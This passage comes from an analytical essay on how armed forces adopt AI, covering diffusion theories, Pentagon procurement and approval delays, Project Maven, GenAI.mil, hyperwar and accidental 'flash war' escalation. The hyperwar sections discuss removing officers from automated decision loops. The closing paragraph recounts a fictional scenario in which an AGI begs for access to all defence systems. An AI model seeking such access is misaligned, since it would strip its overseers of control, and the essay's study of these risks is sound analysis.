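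Ding and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military strength broadly, late and often indirectly. Electricity is their main case. Navies had electric searchlights by the 1880s, but radio and electrical fire control, which helps guns hit distant ships, transformed naval warfare only in the following century. Some of the largest effects were indirect. Electrified factories produced more weapons, and cheap power allowed countries to smelt the aluminium for large fleets of aircraft. Buying searchlights did not give a country these benefits, which depended on a strong electrical industry. If the theory holds for AI, the country with the most engineers who can put ordinary models to use would have the advantage, even if another country has the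 best model.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and they all concern the slow rise of whole economies. Some inventions have changed the balance of power much faster. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. It needed only one specially trained unit with modified bombers, which the air force had set up seven months before the test. It didn't have to spread the bomb through its economy, or even through its army. If advanced AI matters mainly because a small team can use it to disable an enemy's networks, the bomb is a better guide than electricity.

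### Why navies took 20 years to learn to use carriers

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity can explain both the fast cases and the slow ones. In this theory, the spread of a new way of fighting depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is the cost of each unit, allowing for whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational capital required is how far an armed force has to change its training, careers and habits. Horowitz expects organisations to find change easier when they define their purpose broadly, spend money on experiments and haven't had many decades to accumulate rules. An expensive innovation spreads to whoever can pay if it requires little reorganisation, but one that requires a lot spreads slowly even among the rich, and early adopters keep their advantage for longer.

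Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in September 1918, which should have given it a commanding lead. But a few months earlier the government had merged the navy's air arm into the new Royal Air Force, which gave bombers priority over naval aircraft. The navy didn't regain full control of its aircraft until 1939, when it went to war with biplanes.

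The US Navy kept its aviators and gave them their own bureau in 1921. In 1926 Congress reserved the command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, so a pilot could hope to become an admiral. The navy also experimented. On its first carrier, USS Langley, Captain Joseph Reeves had crews park aircraft on the deck between flights instead of lowering each one into the hangar before the next could land. Within a few years, the same ship went from operating about a dozen aircraft to around 40, and almost all of the gain came from new routines. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier USS Saratoga left the battleships behind and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal.

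Japan took the next step in April 1941, when it grouped its carriers into a single striking force. Six of them attacked Pearl Harbor that December, 23 years after Argus entered service. The Soviet Union later built one of the world's largest navies but no carrier fleet comparable to the American one, which it threatened with submarines and missiles instead. Horowitz's theory allows for that choice too, because a country that can't adopt an innovation may still find a way to counter it.

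Institutions explain only part of the 23-year delay, however. The aircraft of 1918 were too weak to sink a well-defended battleship, and no reorganisation could have changed that. Money was short, and without a war nobody could be sure which ideas worked. So the case shows that organisation decided which navy benefited most, but it is weaker evidence of how long the reorganisation had to take.

Commercial firms pay to develop AI models, and an army can rent one for far less than the price of an aircraft carrier. By Horowitz's reasoning, money is therefore less of a barrier, and which armies benefit is mainly a matter of how well they can reorganise. Whether AI requires as much reorganisation as carriers did depends on what it can do without human help.

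### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that AI will make armies depend more on people. He developed the argument with the economist Avi Goldfarb in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They describe AI as a prediction machine that uses data to fill in missing information. When prediction becomes easy, good data and human judgement about what matters become more valuable in war, because prediction has to be combined with them.

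Suppose software examines an aerial photograph and reports a 90% chance that a lorry is carrying ammunition. Whether to attack depends on how bad it would be to kill a farmer by mistake, how the attack would affect negotiations and what the war is for, none of which the photograph shows. If the software finds a hundred such lorries a day where analysts used to find two, officers must make 50 times as many of these decisions. The enemy will also start putting decoys on the road. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, with more people to look after the data and settle disputes over its use.

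In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay applies this to the OODA loop, a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe and automated weapons can act, but Lindsay thinks humans supply the judgement guiding the cycle as much as they did in the Bronze Age.

Commanders can make some of those judgements in advance. A warship's defensive guns can fire on an incoming missile automatically, because almost any captain would want them to and there is no time to ask. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept automation of this kind, where the data is good and the goal is clear. Current AI agents pose a harder problem for their argument, because they also write plans and carry them out. A general sets the aims of a campaign and leaves thousands of smaller judgements to subordinates, who have learned what the general would want. An AI that learned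 the same thing could make many of those judgements, and only the general's own decisions would have to wait for a human.

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, where AGI means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas. He thinks stories about AGI are based on a misunderstanding of what intelligence, organisations and politics are. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn", and argues that today's language models still can't make real moral and institutional commitments. He also notes that AI companies and defence contractors profit from both the hopes and the fears about AGI.

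These are good reasons not to let a machine decide the aims of a war, but they don't justify a probability near zero. Chess programs beat people without caring about winning. Besides, an intelligence explosion would require only AI that is very good at AI research, not Lindsay's AGI.

### If AI can act as a worker

Second Thoughts suggests that people who expect rapid change could reply that earlier technologies forced employers to restructure jobs, whereas AI might adapt itself to the job. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors, but an AI that could do a whole job might read the manuals, learn the office's software and ask colleagues about anything it didn't understand. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls such a system a "drop-in remote worker". He thinks the clumsier models that come before it take so much effort to fit into a business that many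 firms may barely have finished doing so when the drop-in worker arrives. The economic value of AI could then jump.

Institutions can take on workers very quickly when they have to. The US Army grew from about 190,000 soldiers in 1939 to more than 8 million in 1945, and it had to train nearly all of them. AI workers would arrive already trained, and they could help with the reorganisation by drafting the requirements, filling in the security paperwork and writing the training course for their human colleagues. This would shorten delays caused by skilled staff working through a backlog.

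Narayanan doubts that AI will fit into jobs so easily, because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists has grown since then, and Narayanan knows of nobody who has explained this by identifying something radiologists do better than AI. This is good evidence that a tool for reading scans won't replace a doctor, but weaker evidence about an AI that could also talk to the patient, argue with the surgeon and notice that someone had requested the wrong scan.

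A human recruit also has a legal standing that an AI lacks. A security service can investigate the recruit's past, and a court martial can punish disobedience. An army that takes on AI workers has to decide who answers for their mistakes, which files they may open and who may overrule them, and extra intelligence doesn't settle those questions. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi likewise deny that AGI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. AI workers could therefore remove delays caused by a shortage of skill or effort much sooner than delays caused by a need for permission.

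Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast relies on people continuing to withhold permission from an AI system until it has proved itself, which is partly a choice. Second Thoughts suggests that a few early adopters, such as start-ups or lightly regulated countries, might hand over control sooner and outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence against this comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. But a regulator took away Cruise's licence, and no regulator has that power over a state that gives AI more control of its army.

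## How the US military buys, approves and fields AI

In the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, a new AI tool needs permission from several groups. One decides whether the military needs the tool, and others control the money, the contract, the networks and the data. Even if they all agree, soldiers might not use it.

### One tool from idea to routine use

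Suppose an Army aviation office wants software that reads helicopter maintenance records and warns mechanics which part will probably fail next. The times below are rough because they vary enormously between programmes, and some steps can overlap.

| Step | What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Army agrees in writing that it needs the tool | 9 months to over 2 years |
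| Budget | The Army puts the tool in its spending plan and Congress votes the money | About 2 years |
| Contract | Officials choose a supplier and agree terms | 2 to 6 months for a prototype, often over a year for a large competition |
| Security approval | Security staff examine the software and grant an authority to operate | A few months to over a year |
| Testing | Testers try it with ordinary users in realistic conditions | Weeks for simple software, years for a complex weapon |
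| Classified data | The data's owners agree to share it, and the tool gets approval and computers on a secret network | Months, and again for each further network |
| Training | Users learn the tool | Days for simple software, over a year for a large drone |
| Doctrine | The Army rewrites its guidance on how units work and fight | Years |

The budget follows a fixed calendar, so a delay of a few months can become a delay of a year. Suppose the office has its idea in January 2027 and needs nine months to get the requirement approved. By then the Army has submitted its spending plan for fiscal 2029, so the software has to go into the fiscal 2030 plan, and the money arrives in October 2029 at the earliest. If the contract and the security approval then take six months each, mechanics start using the software in October 2030, almost four years after the idea. If the requirement had taken five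 months, they would have started a year sooner.

The same calendar limits how much time AI could save on the paperwork. Even if an AI wrote the requirement and officials approved it in one day, the money would not arrive before October 2028. AI could save more time on the contract. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, write that AI can produce contract documents in hours rather than weeks. Radha Plumb used to run the Pentagon's AI office, and Michael Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who developed the theory of adoption capacity.

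A fast contract doesn't guarantee fast use. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The Navy received an urgent request in 2011 and signed a contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew in 2013. After six more years of development and testing, the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019, then decided in 2024 to get rid of it. Ukraine, which needs cheap drones immediately, has cut its approval time from 1–2 years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when a drone turns out badly, "we simply stop using it".

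The shortest Marine Corps drone course lasts two days, while Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of training. Doctrine usually comes last and is easy to neglect. According to a defence official, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat. The Navy had bought and delivered the software, but without training and doctrine the captain had little reason to trust it.

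### Why successful pilots often go no further

An office that doesn't want to wait for the budget can run a pilot with research money it already has. It can also use a prototype contract called an "other transaction agreement", which avoids many of the ordinary procurement rules. The harder step is turning a successful pilot into a funded programme. People in defence procurement call the gap between the two the "valley of death".

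Suppose the helicopter software passes its trial in March 2028 and the pilot program's funding runs out that September. Even if the Army puts the software into its next spending plan, regular funding can't start until October 2029. The supplier has to survive the year in between, which is hard for a small company. The officer who championed the software may also have moved to another post by then, as officers do every few years.

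A pilot may also have worked only because the supplier's engineers sat beside the mechanics, somebody cleaned up the records, and a temporary security approval covered a single base. A funded programme has to work at many bases without that help. In 2024 the manager of an Army project that supplies AI to other programmes said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

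The Defence Department's Replicator initiative, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, had given it no separate budget line, to avoid new bureaucracy. But the armed services supplied the money and required Replicator to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and separate offices managed the aircraft and the munition of the most common one, the Switchblade. America's shortage of drone factories also slowed delivery.

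Asking Congress for a separate budget is no easier. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, asked a House subcommittee for money to experiment with. He recalled feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes" as members asked what every line of the request would buy.

Some pilot programmes should be cancelled, and the military isn't good at that either. The Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. Units began to leave their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, then an Army aviation officer, says the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing.

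Other prototypes do reach the field. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. The company had copied a proven Iranian design, and the contract came through a programme set up in 2022 to speed up purchases of new technology. Plumb and Horowitz cite a project to link the military's command centres, which produced a first usable version in 18 months and expanded worldwide six months later. They credit this to changing the technology and the working methods together, though Plumb's former office led the project.

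*Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract* (McMiler, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army moved Anduril's command-and-control software from trials with a division to use across a corps, a larger formation. The contract could be worth $1.8 billion over five years, but its base period covers only $162.8 million, about 9% of the total.

### The eight barriers in Carnegie's study

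Steckler works at GovAI, a research organisation with roots in the AI-safety community, but the study belongs firmly to the tradition that treats adoption as the slow step. It sorts the obstacles into eight groups:

| Barrier | Example | What Steckler would do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Fund more research |
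| Culture | The Army kept the Shadow after units had given up on it | Reward honest reports of failure and drop what doesn't work |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices managed the Switchblade | Remove steps, but set minimum standards |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Sustain political support for investment |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that avoiding Chinese parts makes drones 100 times more expensive to build | Back small firms and work with allies |
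| Testing | The Fire Scout needed six years between first flight and clearance | Modernise it with better test ranges, simulations and mock attacks |
| Integration | The warship's captain postponed the update | Put technical experts in fighting units and build shared infrastructure |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Keep human authority over the use of force and make it clear who is accountable |

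Steckler would reduce most of these barriers but keep testing and oversight in a modernised form, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. Rushing can also cause delays. The THAAD missile-defence system began testing in 1995 and failed for years, which its manufacturer blamed partly on hurried development. The first one didn't enter service until 2008. The Pentagon nevertheless cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% in May 2025.

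Autonomous drones are especially hard to field because they face all eight barriers at once. A drone has to recognise its surroundings through smoke and rain, with a computer small enough to carry, while an enemy tries to deceive it. The military and its suppliers have to build it in large numbers, keep it away from friendly aircraft and decide when it may kill. Suitable training data is also scarce. Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, but nobody has comparable data from a war that hasn't started.

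Partial autonomy has spread in Ukraine before full autonomy works. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But every system still needs at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

Steckler suggests that the Pentagon use drones as its benchmark, since solving their problems would prepare it for other kinds of AI. Drones are a sensible benchmark for reform but a poor guide to how long fielding AI in general will take, because software for analysing intelligence doesn't need a factory or an airframe. The study also relies on cases and interviews and doesn't estimate how many months each barrier adds, so it can't establish which barrier sets the pace.

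A major war would remove some of the delays. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to disappear first, and cultural resistance to fade once soldiers see the harm done by the old methods. Manufacturing and training would still take time. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, but the first didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them effectively.

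### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven has been through almost every step in the table. In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a team under Shanahan to bring machine learning to the department, since hiring another 1,000 intelligence analysts wasn't realistic (Trajectory Magazine, *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, 2017). The project used AI to find objects in drone video and other imagery. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*).

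In 2022 the Pentagon began dividing Project Maven between its new AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. Congress hadn't passed a budget when the fiscal year began that October, and the continuing resolution it passed instead held spending at the previous level and left no money for the move. The AI office's deputy head said nothing else was preventing the full transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). NGA took operational control in January 2023 (C4ISRNet, 2023, *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*).

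NGA's part became a programme of record, with its own approved requirement and budget line, on 7 November 2023, six and a half years after Work set up the team. The agency told Defense Daily (2023) that it had done more than two years' worth of work on requirements, documents and approvals in nine months.

The name Maven now also refers to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and other military data on a digital map. Palantir won a $480 million contract for it in May 2024. Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025) reported that a year later the department added $795 million for more licences, raising the total to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029.

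The Maven Smart System spread before it had a secure place in the budget. By March 2026, every combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each region, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a programme of record. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) dates the memo to 9 March and gives the deadline as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the new status would protect Maven's funding from one budget to the next, and the Army would manage all its contracts.

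Dating Maven's adoption by this second programme of record would therefore put it at least several months too late. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and the war against Iran drove much of the growth (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised staff at every level of the commands it listed. An updated implementation plan was to follow separately (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

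Other evidence suggests that work has changed too. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). When an organisation switches off an old system, its staff have to work in the new one. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

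Bureaucratic delay accounts for only part of Maven's nine years. AI was much weaker in 2017, and engineers had to build the software and connect it to many sources of data. A better model in 2018 would have shortened some of that work, but Congress wouldn't have passed a budget any sooner.

### A chatbot for three million people

GenAI.mil spread far faster. The department launched the platform in December 2025 to give soldiers, civilian staff and contractors commercial chatbots for office work, starting with Google's Gemini. By early July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026).

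The platform could grow quickly because it avoided most of the sequence. The chatbots already existed, they ran on an unclassified network, and tasks such as summarising documents didn't require new doctrine. Security approval still took time. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the department added ChatGPT on 31 August only after months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's Grok joined the same day.

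The published user counts for GenAI.mil are hard to reconcile. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that James Mazol, a senior research official, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Within two days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given in total. Mazol may have been repeating the number from July. Earlier, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June, three times Mazol's later estimate of near-daily users.

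Even an accurate user count would mainly measure access and willingness to try the tool. Some people log in because they have to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said staff may not bring work to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. A person who asks for one summary and a person who reorganises a whole job around AI each count as one user.

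Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil couldn't read their inbox, connect to other software or build agents. The time saving is one person's estimate, and the claim about agents seems to conflict with the department's report in April that staff had built 100,000 of them on the platform. Access may differ between offices, or people may be using "agent" for anything from a saved prompt to a system that does a whole job.

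So far the clearest uses are clerical, such as the one described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). A task force has also begun to change how some Army units work, including the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). To show that AI had changed operations, the Pentagon would have to report something like faster repairs, smaller staffs or different tactics.

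Mazol plans to extend the newest models to secret and top-secret networks, where a shortage of computers is a bigger problem. The department can't train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre, so it has asked Congress to pay for secure ones. Steckler puts the request at $4.2 billion, and Congress had not approved it by August 2026.

### Replacing Anthropic's models

The department has also shown that it can change models quickly on classified networks once the surrounding system is in place. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven when the company and the department fell out in February 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

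Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models by 10 September. It had moved Maven months earlier and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

This weakens the example of an army that needs 24 months to get each new model and so receives one that is 12 generations old. An army that already has the contract, network, data connections and trained users may need only to replace the model. If that takes six months and a laboratory still produces a better model every two months, the army is three generations behind.

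But Michael has an interest in making the move look easy. He said that Maven's users much preferred new versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no test results. The last 10% may also be the hardest to move. And the department gave up a working model over a dispute about contract terms, so an institution can slow its own adoption even when the technology is already in use.

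### Reforms since 2025

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the department's leaders, into its research and engineering branch. Plumb and Horowitz warned that this would make AI look like a research project and send it back through the slow budget process. Access to chatbots has grown enormously since then, so the move didn't stop their adoption. It's less clear whether new AI tools can now become funded programmes more easily.

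The department has also abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its notoriously slow process for approving requirements. It is replacing its programme executive offices with "portfolio acquisition executives", each of whom controls a group of related programmes. A single executive might have prevented the division of responsibility for the Switchblade. But Steckler points out that the F-35 fighter has had one joint office since 2001 and still suffered more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. The old requirements process also showed companies what the military needed.

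The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force and for reinventing how the military works rather than adding AI to existing routines. It also aimed to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. That is ambitious for a new supplier, since ChatGPT went through months of testing before it joined GenAI.mil, but security staff may approve later versions faster once they know the service.

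Few of the reforms have had time to show results. Ainsworth (2026) told Congress in written testimony on Air Force space procurement that officials had nominated the new executives in less than 60 days, but that their offices couldn't fully start until the department approved a plan for each. The fast cases are weak evidence for the reforms, because SpektreWorks won its contract through a programme from 2022 and GenAI.mil launched a month before the AI strategy. An Army history of procurement reform from 1960 to 2009 found that repeated studies had recommended similar changes but led to only minor improvements. The department also lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025, including people who knew how to get a programme approved.

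The department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, according to a release that Newsroom America republished on 13 November 2026. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name doesn't mean the office has superhuman AI. Stanley, who still runs the office, said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.

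But the office has become harder to follow from outside. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website listed only Stanley and a deputy. An anonymous source said that several senior posts were empty and that the Maven director, whose appointment had been reported only in August, had already left. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running Maven.

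## Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Armed forces take years to buy and approve AI, but some military writers expect that once forces have it, combat will become too fast for people to follow. The defence community has its own theory of runaway speed, about decisions in battle rather than laboratory research.

### Allen and Husain's hyperwar

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, set out the theory in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. "Hyperwar" was an old word for a war with many theatres at once. Allen and Husain redefined it as a conflict in which people still set the broad aims but machines make almost all the decisions, so the time between noticing something and acting on it shrinks to nearly nothing.

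Husain and Allen, in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their book, explain why they think such a force would win. Human commanders get tired and can make only so many decisions a day, but an army can copy a program onto as many computers as it owns. Robots also don't need food or medical evacuation. Software could gather scattered drones at one point, have them attack before the enemy could send help, and then scatter them again, so a small force could beat a much larger one a piece at a time.

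The evidence for all this is thin. Allen and Husain compare hyperwar to earlier changes such as the rifled musket and blitzkrieg, and they illustrate it with invented battles. To support their claim that fatigue weakens commanders, they cite research in which hungry judges made worse decisions, but critics have attributed much of that result to the order in which the judges heard their cases. Husain also had a commercial interest in selling AI.

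In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain was more careful. He expected that firing a weapon might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in smaller conflicts, and that people would still decide whether to start wars. He said that giving machines control too early would be unsafe, but that keeping too much human control would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

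Husain also thought that AI would reduce the value of good training, which has long been an American advantage. A country with poor pilots could train one excellent program in simulation and copy it into every aircraft. That would remove the need to train pilots, one of the slowest steps in adopting a new weapon, though the country would still have to build or buy the aircraft.

### The battlefield singularity in Chinese military writing

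A similar idea appeared in China at about the same time. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected combat to reach a point where the human mind could no longer keep up. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop", where they approve each decision, to being "on the loop", where they supervise the machines without taking part in every decision. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded.

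Elsa Kania, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read widely in Chinese sources, but her sources for the battlefield singularity all trace back to one article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. It was published on 18 March 2016, three days after the program AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Kania found that the match had fascinated senior Chinese officers, who held seminars about it. One commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is weak because Go players take turns and can see every piece.

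Kania didn't present the singularity as Chinese policy. She found no agreed theory of AI in warfare within the PLA, and some of its writers warned that AI was not all-powerful. According to the NZ Herald, she acknowledged that much of her research was speculative. She also thought the PLA's habit of concentrating authority at the top could either encourage or discourage reliance on AI, since commanders who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine or might be just as reluctant to hand decisions to it.

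Later studies drew on more sources. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles and described the PLA as planning for battlefields dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. In CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, strategists expect the advantage to go to whoever best combines human creativity with machine calculation, which leaves people a larger role than Chen did. Chinese and American writers didn't develop their views independently, however. Kania noted that the PLA had mostly adapted its ideas about combining humans and machines from American writing.

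### Why a faster decision cycle is supposed to win

Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity both rely on the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, which the US Air Force fighter pilot John Boyd described. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and carries it out. If the enemy turns again before the pilot has finished, the pilot is responding to a situation that no longer exists. The Christian Science Monitor's *OODA* reported in 1999 that the US military believed it could effectively paralyse an enemy by going through the loop faster.

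The value of extra speed depends on the target. Suppose a missile launcher fires and then drives away after 20 minutes. If an attacker takes 45 minutes to find it, choose a weapon and strike, the launcher will be gone. An attacker who takes 15 minutes will destroy it. Cutting the time further to 15 seconds might stop a second launch but otherwise gains little. A ship with 60 seconds to stop an incoming missile, however, benefits from every second it saves.

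Speed of this kind puts pressure on armed forces to remove people from the loop. Suppose software on that ship needs two seconds to identify a threat and choose a response, and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve it. Removing the officer saves 30 seconds, while doubling the software's speed saves only one. As the software gets faster, the officer accounts for more of the remaining delay. Moving the officer "on the loop", where they can veto an action but don't have to approve it, preserves little human control, because someone who needs ten seconds to understand what is happening can't stop an action that takes two.

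The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* adds the effect of competition. If an adversary lets its machines act without approval, its decision cycle runs at machine speed while the American one waits for a person. The article applies this only to decisions where the difference in speed is decisive, and would keep people in charge of planning, intelligence and logistics. But the mere fear that an adversary might remove its officers from these decisions is enough to pressure American planners to do the same. They would struggle to check whether it had, because software settings don't show up in satellite images.

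Johnson (2022) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that using AI in command makes human involvement more important at every level. Boyd's cycle includes orienting as well as acting, and a force that misunderstands the situation will only make its mistakes sooner if it acts faster. This fits Lindsay's view that armies that automate prediction need more human judgement. It's a good argument about planning a campaign, but the ship's officer would still have no more time to decide.

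### How automated forces could escalate by accident

Two automated forces could also start a fight that neither government wanted. For example, one navy might have drones that jam any radar tracking them, while a rival navy has ships that treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at the source. The first navy's ships automatically fire back at whatever shot down the drone. Each rule is reasonable, and each navy may have tested its own rules thoroughly, but nobody has tested them together because both navies keep them secret. If a drone strays too close, the navies could be exchanging missiles within a minute or two, before either captain knows why. Each government would then mistake the software error for a deliberate attack and might order a real one.

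Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Kania's report, calls this a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices fell by about 9% that day, mostly within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another. Prices began to recover after an exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but no equivalent body could pause two rival navies.

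No war is known to have started this way, so the case rests on analogies and smaller accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, largely automatic American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. These were mistakes within an alliance, and nobody shot back. People make similar mistakes without AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed its overwhelmed crew. Automation might well make such errors rarer, but a single error could set off many more actions before anyone had time to step in.

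### How hyperwar differs from an intelligence explosion

Hyperwar resembles an intelligence explosion in that both have a feedback loop and a point at which people fall behind. But the loops work differently:

| | Intelligence explosion | Hyperwar |
|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | AI research | Decisions in combat |
| What drives the loop | Better AI helps to build the next AI | Each side's speed pushes the other to react faster |
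| When people fall behind | They can no longer contribute much to the research | They can no longer approve or stop each action in time |
| What must already exist | A company with capable AI, chips and data | Rival forces with automated weapons, sensors and networks |

Research can keep producing new abilities, but speeding up a combat cycle only removes delay, which can't shrink below zero. Suppose the ship in the earlier example fires a missile that takes four minutes to reach its target. Without the officer, the attack takes 242 seconds instead of 272, which is 11% less. Better software can then save at most two more seconds. To save more than that, the navy needs a faster missile, which engineers have to design and a factory has to build.

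Hyperwar therefore presupposes the slow fielding that security analysts describe elsewhere, and an analyst can consistently expect both slow procurement and very fast combat. Reactions in hyperwar take seconds, but the competition that leads both sides to automate takes years. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) themselves described America's challenge as encouraging organisations to change, since the technology was already arriving. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China in AI models at three to seven months and calls it effectively meaningless for war, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the magazine that a rival could soon cancel out such a lead by making better use of AI to speed up its operations.

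The last step could be sudden, however. An armed force might spend ten years fielding automated weapons that require human approval, then remove that requirement on the first night of a crisis, without any new contract or training. Hyperwar would become possible only after years of procurement, but a frightened government could then start it at any time.

### A war between two AGIs

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, opens with a story that combines the two ideas about speed. In the story, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering. The American government seizes control of the technology, and the next few years bring a century's worth of scientific progress. The American AGI begs for access to all defence systems, arguing that only it can stop the Chinese one.

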